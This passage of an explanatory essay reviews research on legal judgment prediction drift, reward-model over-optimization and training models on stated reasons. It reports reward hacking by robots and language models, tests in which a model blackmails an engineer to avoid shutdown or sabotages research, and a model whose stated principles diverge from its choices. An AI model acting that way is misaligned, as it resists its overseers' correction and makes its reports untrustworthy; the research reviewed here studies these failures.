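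Laws often change. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of legal question answering, compares the statutes cited in Thai court decisions with the text in force on September 1, 2026. Most of the decisions cite law that has since changed. An amendment does not always affect the result of a case, but a model cannot tell from old verdicts when it would. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict judgments after 31 kinds of statutory change. According to the summary in *TW-LegalBench* (2026), leading models fell back on outdated legal concepts from their training data.

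Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured the effect of time on 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial rulings. The models received the facts section of each ruling and had to output whether the court granted the claim fully, partly or not at all. The table gives the macro-F1 scores, out of 100, of two sizes of a general language model:

| Training period | Test period | Smaller model | Larger model |
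|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 68.2 |
| 2008–2013 | 2022–2026 | 46.9 | 41.0 |
| 2022–2026 | 2022–2026 | 60.3 | 59.1 |

The models trained on the early rulings lost 20.3 and 27.2 points on the recent ones. Some of that loss occurred because the recent rulings are harder to predict, even for models trained on rulings from the same period. The models trained on the early rulings scored 13.4 and 18.1 points lower than those models.

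Ovcharov attributes the decline to changes in the law and court procedure, including martial law and new crimes such as collaborationism. New crimes can't explain much, because the data contain no criminal cases. A change in the mix of outcomes may explain some of the decline, since dismissed claims rose from about 22% of the early rulings to a third of the recent ones, and the models' scores fell most on dismissals.

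Learning the reasons would not protect a model from every such change. If a legislature raised the pension age for Bench-Capon's invented benefit, a model that had learned the old age perfectly would start making mistakes. But someone who knows that the model applies an age threshold can change one number, whereas someone whose model relies on a shortcut has to retrain it on new cases. If only the wording of the documents changes, a model that relies on reasons should keep working. The Ukrainian experiment cannot separate these situations, because the law, the courts and the disputes changed together.

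When Ovcharov trained the models on the three periods in date order, their scores on the most recent rulings rose by 16.5 and 19.0 points, and they did not get worse on the oldest ones. But this retraining requires rulings under the new law, and none exist yet when the first people go to court under a new statute.

### Writing for the model

A surface regularity can also stop holding because people learn about it. Suppose half of all claims are weak, and the phrase "claimant failed to" appears in the descriptions of 80% of weak claims and 20% of strong ones. A claim without the phrase is then strong 80% of the time. If advisers remove the phrase from half of the weak claims that contain it, that figure falls to 57%, though no claim has become stronger.

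Rewording a claim to improve a private forecast would only mislead the client. It becomes useful to the client when the forecast influences someone else, such as a court official who ranks applications. Pasquale and Cashwell expect richer litigants to gain most from predictive tools, and they want anyone who uses one during litigation to tell the judge and the other side. Disclosure would make litigation fairer, but more people could also learn from it which words improve a forecast.

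The harm this does depends on what the model has learned. An employer can get a better result from the phrase model just by influencing the wording, but to get one from the hearing model, the employer has to hold a hearing, or lie about it and risk exposure at the tribunal.

### Robots trained on a learned reward

Training another system to get high scores from a reward model is a severe test of that model, because the training pushes the system toward whatever the model overvalues. Tien, He and colleagues demonstrated this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using simulated robots that had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

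Each task had a true reward, a formula that scored how well the robot did. The researchers recorded 324 runs of varying quality by mixing random actions into the behavior of a skilled robot. A program used the true reward to pick the better run in every possible pair, which produced 52,326 preference labels. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a new robot on the reward model's scores. For comparison, they trained another robot directly on the true reward.

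| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of robot trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success of robot trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward's score for the first robot | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the second robot | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that, in every task, the reward model gave a higher score to the robot that did worse than to the one that did better. The robots that failed had learned to do what earned high scores, so their failure was not caused by problems in their own training.

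In the feeding task, the true reward includes a penalty for the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The reward model's input included the difference between their positions, which can be negative or positive. In nearly all the recorded runs, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The reward model learned to favor a higher signed difference instead of a smaller distance. Reduced to one dimension, the two rules compare like this:

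| Position of the spoon | Reward based on distance | Reward based on signed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 30 cm behind the mouth | −30 | +30 |

The rules agree whenever the spoon is in front of the face, so comparing runs there could not distinguish them. The test pairs came from the same kind of run and rarely exposed the error. The learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved farther behind the mouth, so it ranked a spoon behind the person's head above one that delivered the food. The spoon's position is a relevant input, but the reward model learned the wrong rule for it, as some of Bench-Capon's networks did with age. Removing irrelevant inputs did not fix the problem.

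The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training runs, speed correlated with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. For example, a weight of 0.01 would add 0.02 to the score at a speed of 2, which would change few comparisons, but 1 point at a speed of 100. Removing speed and the other irrelevant inputs greatly improved the robot's performance.

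These labels came from an exact formula, so human error cannot explain the failures. But all 52,326 pairs came from 324 runs, which limited the variety of the data. The reward models also did not fail in this way on every task. For a simulated running robot, the model trained on the most data correctly scored the better robot higher. Tien and colleagues think this task was easier because its true reward depends essentially on one input, forward speed.

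### Language models trained against a score

The same problem can arise when a chatbot developer uses a reward model to select answers. In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a chatbot gives a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the quality, plus 0.4 for an irrelevant feature that only the bad answer has. The good answer gets a reward of 0.54, the mediocre one 0.36, and the bad one 0.64.

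This reward would rank about 92% of randomly drawn pairs of different answers correctly, because the bad answer is so rare. Now suppose the developer draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward:

| Answers drawn | Chance of keeping the bad answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

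Choosing the highest-reward answer from four improves quality, but choosing it from 100 makes quality much worse than it would be without any selection, even though the average reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, observed this effect in small language models. They used a much larger reward model in place of human raters, so they could compare the learned reward with the standard behind the labels. After one round of labeling and training, the score by that standard improved at first but fell below zero in the models that moved furthest from their starting point.

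*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rubrics, which are scoring checklists. A language model trained on medical questions reached its best score on a separate benchmark, 31.2%, around training step 240. By step 600, its score on the training rubrics had risen to 72%, but its benchmark score had fallen to about 28%. On science questions, the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak.

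A reward model that reasons before scoring isn't necessarily less vulnerable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which such models consistently did better on validation tests than models that output only an answer. The advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers used the reward models to train other models. Higher accuracy on ordinary answers was thus a poor guide to how well a reward model would work in training, as Tien and colleagues also found with their robots.

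A legal example shows how poorly a score can reflect the task. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on a handwritten score that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, but not correctness. Citations and jargon increased more than tenfold, while accuracy on 320 yes/no legal questions fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%.

This does not mean that the model forgot the law, since the share of responses containing an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 10.9%. Many responses probably ended before they reached the answer, which had to come last, because the score rewarded more words than the length limit allowed. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. Repeating the test with a higher limit would help settle this.

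### When an imperfect reward is enough

An imperfect reward can still be useful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. An error causes trouble when it favors outputs that training or selection can reach. Depending on the conditions, more optimization can steadily improve quality, reduce it from the start, improve it and then reduce it, or reduce it and then improve it. In the example above, a developer who stopped at four answers would benefit from the reward despite its flaw.

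Developers can also collect new labels as the system changes. Wolf and colleagues did this four times, each time labeling the latest model's answers and training a new reward model. They got the best results by combining the labels from all rounds and restarting the language model from its original version. The model's score by the raters' standard then stayed positive even when it had moved far from that version. Gains slowed after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained.

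Tien and colleagues had less success with fresh labels. They added comparisons involving the robot's latest behavior for 50 rounds, but the robot still performed poorly, possibly because they kept training the same robot instead of restarting it. An over-optimized language model also failed to recover when Wolf and colleagues continued training it, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether continued training was the cause.

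Choosing comparisons that separate the competing explanations may help. In one task from *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024), an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so still water coincides with reaching the goal in successful runs. Some reward models learned to reward still water, which the agent can produce by stopping anywhere. Asking for the comparisons expected to be most informative, and ranking all the chosen runs, raised the average return from 12.9 to 18.1. The evidence for an improvement is modest because each method had only five training runs.

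New labels can correct what a reward model has learned wrongly about its raters, but not a mistake that the raters share. Wolf and colleagues used the same simulated rater to provide the labels and to judge the results, so their experiment could not detect such a mistake.

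## Does training on stated reasons help?

People can explain their decisions as well as supply more labels. With CATO's 26 factors for trade-secret cases, a court's stated reason can settle eight times as many combinations of facts as its verdict alone, but only if the learner treats the reason as binding, which most training methods don't do.

### Explaining a few cases

Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006), in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, built a learner that does treat reasons as binding. They illustrate it with three loan applications:

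| Applicant | Pays regularly | Rich | Hair | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs. Brown | no | yes | blond | approved |
| Mr. Grey | no | no | grey | refused |
| Miss White | yes | no | blond | approved |

The rule "approve blond applicants" fits all three decisions. It is also simpler than the sensible rule, which approves anyone who is rich or pays regularly, so a learner that favors simple rules would choose hair color. Suppose the manager adds that Mrs. Brown got credit because she is rich. The learner must now find a rule that covers her case and includes "rich" as a condition, which excludes the rule based on hair color alone. But "approve applicants who are rich and blond" still qualifies, so the explanation eliminates some rules and leaves more than one.

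The researchers tried this on Bench-Capon's fictional welfare benefit, with 1,680 claims for training and 720 for testing. Without explanations, the learner found six rules and got 99% of the test claims right. The rules included the conditions on capital, marriage and absence from the UK, an age limit of 60, and one of the ten ways to miss two years of contributions. None covered distance, and one refused anyone over 89, which was not a condition of the benefit.

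The program then selected the training claim that it most often got wrong in internal checks, and an expert explained that claim's verdict. After seven such explanations, the learner had dropped the false rule and found both distance rules, though with a threshold of 735 instead of the true 750. It now got only one test claim wrong. Accuracy had risen by less than a percentage point, even though the rules had improved greatly.

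Some remaining errors show the limits of the method. The expert explained one refusal by listing three years without contributions, although any two would have been enough. One of the learner's final rules requires all three, an unnecessary detail copied from the explanation. The learner also missed the rule that men must be 65. No man between 60 and 65 in the training data failed on age alone, so the learner never made a mistake that would have led the program to request an explanation of that rule.

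Explanations also helped when some labels were wrong. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the training labels with coin tosses, accuracy was 88.7% without explanations and 92.0% with them. But the explained claims kept their correct labels, and the explanations were true, which we can't assume of real judges or raters.

### Marking the reason for a preference

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected reasons along with preference labels. People watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot driving to a goal, chose the better clip, and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The data set has 350 comparisons. A small neural network turns each clip into an internal representation, from which it calculates both a score and a probability for each reason. Training minimizes

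L = L_pref + 0.2 · L_reason + 0.001 · L_reg

L_pref is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty for the person's choice. The penalty for the reasons is

L_reason = −Σ [c · ln ĉ + (1 − c) · ln(1 − ĉ)]

where the sum runs over the possible reasons, c is 1 if the person ticked a reason and 0 otherwise, and ĉ is the network's probability for it. L_reg penalizes scores that are large or change abruptly from one moment to the next.

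Suppose the network gives the chosen clip a 0.73 probability of being preferred, so the penalty is 0.31. The person ticked "safe clearance", which the network gave a probability of 0.7, but not "shorter path", which it gave 0.4. The penalty for the reasons is −ln 0.7 − ln 0.6 = 0.87, which adds 0.17 to the total.

The researchers then trained robots on the task's own reward plus the learned one, which they multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2. Three people also compared the robots' paths without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives percentages, with the result for a weight of 0.1 first:

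| Training of the reward model | Robot reached the goal safely | People preferred its path |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7 / 65.0 | 33.1 / 23.1 |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3 / 68.3 | 65.4 / 66.6 |
| Preferences and score penalty | 75.0 / 81.7 | 68.3 / 81.8 |
| All three | 78.3 / 73.3 | 67.2 / 80.0 |

Training on reasons as well as preferences roughly doubled how often people preferred the robot's path at the lower weight, and nearly tripled it at the higher one. But the penalty on large and abrupt scores, which uses no information about people's reasons, did as well or better. The success rates seem to come from about 60 trials per method, so differences of ten points could be due to chance.

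Predicting reasons may have helped only by making it harder for the network to fit quirks of a small data set. Training another network on the same reasons, shuffled at random between comparisons, would test this. The network also does not calculate the score from the predicted reasons, so it could predict "safe clearance" perfectly and still give clearance no weight in the score.

### Inferring reasons from choices

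Most preference data sets contain no explanations, so some researchers have language models propose them. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, from 2024, has a model suggest principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges similar principles, tests how well each one reproduces the choices, and keeps the best. Another model then judges new pairs by the resulting list.

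When the researchers labeled invented examples by known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, the method often found principles close to those rules. With real raters, there are no known rules to check the principles against. The researchers acknowledge that several lists of principles may explain the same data equally well, and that their paper can't show whether raters used any of them. Some of the lists included instructions for the judge to prefer wordy or redundant answers, which the raters probably did not do consciously.

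In one of its experiments, the researchers reversed every label in a set of human preference labels. Without a list of principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With principles inferred from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs. The raters had chosen the opposite answer every time, so a principle can predict labels well without being anyone's reason for them.

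*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) lets people correct the inferences. Two options usually differ in many ways at once. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wanted small classes, but the choice also fits a liking for names early in the alphabet. Language models have learned a good deal about which explanations are sensible, so the researchers had one write reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condense the reasons into ten considerations, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for movies. The preference model starts with 4,096 numbers describing each option, and the method finds the combination of those numbers that best tracks each consideration. A person's preferences are then represented by ten weights, one for each consideration.

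In two experiments, about 450 people each made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas or between movies. After each choice, some of them saw three inferences in plain words, such as how much they liked emotional films. They could either confirm or remove each inference, or move it along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The fitted weights θ minimize

penalty for the choices + (λ/2)·‖θ‖² + (μ/2)·‖θ − θ̄‖²

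where θ̄ is the set of weights implied by the person's edits, μ determines how much the edits count, and λ discourages large weights. The table shows the change in accuracy on choices kept out of the fitting, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named considerations instead of ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding confirmed or removed inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
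| Adding inferences edited on the scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Random directions are easy to beat. The researchers also compared the named considerations with the ten directions along which the options vary most, which a standard statistical method finds without reference to meaning. The named considerations worked better for dilemmas but only about as well for movies. For movies, the gain in the first row may therefore come from using a few informative directions rather than from their sensible names. Names still have a practical advantage, because people can't correct a direction they can't describe.

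People's edits helped less as the model saw more of their choices. This fits the idea that reasons and verdicts partly substitute for each other.

The movie results are also a reason not to judge a summary by whether people endorse it. When people confirmed and removed inferences, predictions of their movie choices did not improve, but they clearly preferred the summary with their edits to the one without. This is unsurprising, since they had helped to write it. The choice-blindness experiments showed that people also defend choices they never made, so a person's agreement with a principle is weak evidence that it drove their choice.

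### Judges that write before they score

A reward model can also produce reasons when it scores an answer. Some models write a critique of each answer before scoring it, and others check the answer against a rubric. What the model writes can influence the score, but the model still has the answer in its input and could score it by length or style regardless.

The principles inferred from the reversed labels conflict with the judge's usual preferences, so they test whether written principles can change its verdicts. GPT-4o's large shift shows that they did. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given principles from the same source, did no better than chance. Both models are old, but the contrast shows that a rubric's effect depends on the judge as well as on its content.

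Critiques need a different test because the model writes them itself. A researcher could replace a critique that identifies a factual error with one that reports no error, then measure how much the score changes. If the score barely changes, the critique had little influence on it. Sadhu and colleagues ran a similar test on the legal authorities that models cited for their verdicts.

Hiding the answer from the scoring step would force the score to depend on the critique. But the critique could still be biased. A model that favors long answers might find more faults in short ones. So the test also needs pairs of answers that differ only in length, to check whether length alone changes the critiques.

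A reward model may not be safe to train against even if its critique determines the score, because reward models that reason before scoring have often lost their advantage in training.

### Teaching a chatbot why

Chatbot developers have begun to train models on explanations of how they should behave. Anthropic publishes a document of principles, called a constitution, for its Claude models. Its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, argues that giving reasons for the principles makes training more likely to produce good values.

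*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant comparison. Its tests give a model a goal in a fictional workplace and an opportunity to achieve it by wrongdoing, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut the model down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the opportunity 22% of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

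The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided the wrongdoing. They produced a second set with more ethical reasoning by adding instructions to the prompts, for example to be transparent and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model had to learn from the responses alone. They also built a third set, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice.

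| Training data | Rate of wrongdoing |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Dilemmas, right action | 15% |
| Dilemmas, right action and ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |
| Advice to users, rewritten to fit the constitution | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 demonstrations of the right action had little effect, while training on responses with explicit ethical reasoning nearly eliminated the wrongdoing. The result was similar when every training set had the same number of dialogues. The reasoning was part of the visible response because the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking step.

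This is good evidence that the content of the responses matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. In the published excerpts, the response written under the additional instructions also included a plan to document the problem and object through proper channels. The second set therefore showed better conduct as well as better explanations. A stricter experiment would keep the conduct identical and compare relevant explanations with irrelevant ones of the same length.

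The advice data are stronger evidence of learning that carries over to new situations, because giving advice is so unlike the test. A model trained on dilemmas that resemble the test can score well by learning something narrower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained that way.

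OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to apply written policies. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how a reasoning model first receives a user's request with the relevant safety policies, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. The same model or a weaker one is then trained to produce that reasoning and answer from the request alone, so it has to recall the policies.

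The reasoning may not need to be elaborate for training on it to help. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) mentions research in which training on simple reasoning improved safety about as much as training on elaborate reasoning. If so, some of the benefit may come from having the model reason about a request at all.

In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, around five values. It argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), says that current models do not yet fully meet the new standard and that OpenAI is exploring training methods to help them internalize it.

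Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the Model Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If three principles all favor refusing a request, the example doesn't show how much each one counts. Bench-Capon's networks had the same problem with claims that failed several conditions at once. An explanation helps with such examples only if it identifies which reason would have been enough on its own.

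### Do the lessons last?

Developers can also train a model on documents about the principles before it learns to chat. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI characters, with narration that gives the characters' reasons. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs.

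OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much weaker effect. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents that show AI systems behaving well and explain why they avoided the alternative. They trained a second copy on documents about AI systems behaving badly, and a third on neither. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good behavior did best and the copy trained on bad behavior did worst. In more realistic test conversations, those two copies did about equally well, and both did as well as or better than the third. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the three copies showed no clear difference.

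If stories about bad behavior work as well as stories about good behavior, the reasons in the stories can't explain the benefit. The researchers suggest that both kinds of story may make the topic more prominent to the model.

A difference in the later training may partly explain the conflicting results. Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behavior, which the constitution also recommends. OpenAI's later training was mainly mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training, so nothing in it reinforced what the documents taught. The companies also used different documents and models, so neither result refutes the other.

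### When the verdicts contradict the explanation

The main objection to training on stated reasons is that a model can learn which explanations usually accompany which verdicts, and produce them fluently, while its answers still depend on something else. The reply is that explanations can exclude rules that would fit the verdicts alone, even if the model learns the explanations imperfectly. Experiments in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) support both sides.

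Researchers invented a world in which an AI system assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes a charter that ranks crews by qualifications and past work, without mentioning cost. Another describes assigning crews to maximize profit. The researchers trained one copy of a language model on each set, then gave both copies the same 8,192 example assignments. In every example, the charter and the profit motive favored the same crew, so either rule could explain the assignments.

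On new voyages where the two rules disagreed, the copy trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy trained on profit chose the profitable crew 92% of the time. Both copies had learned from the same verdicts, so the difference came from the documents, as expected if the reply is right.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite rule. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first copy, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. The first copy's change is partly a sensible response to the data, because profit now explained all 8,192 examples, including the 2% that the charter did not. But real records contain errors. If a few percent of raters' choices reward style over accuracy, and few other examples separate the two, an explanation that accuracy matters may not keep the model from learning to favor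 style.

The first copy now usually chose the cheaper crew, but in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change. In a separate experiment, a model that wrote out its thinking often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues can't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Either way, the written reasoning did not reliably determine the answer. Similarly, law students' ratings of the reasoning in GPT-5.4's legal analyses had almost no correlation with whether its verdicts were right.

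Explanations were also a poor substitute for examples of a rule in use. In another experiment, every example followed the charter, but the examples demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. These gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples. With an invented programming language, compliance with rules that the examples did not demonstrate fell during training on the examples.

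These experiments used few models, mostly with one training run each, and the researchers acknowledge that leading developers may have better methods. Still, they show how a neural network differs from the learner that Možina and colleagues built. Given "because she is rich" as the reason for Mrs. Brown's loan, that learner rejects any rule for her case that omits this reason, so it cannot explain the loan by her hair color alone. Ordinary training imposes no such constraint on a network. If the network recites the charter but picks crews by price, the training penalty will correct it only on examples where the charter and the price lead to different choices.
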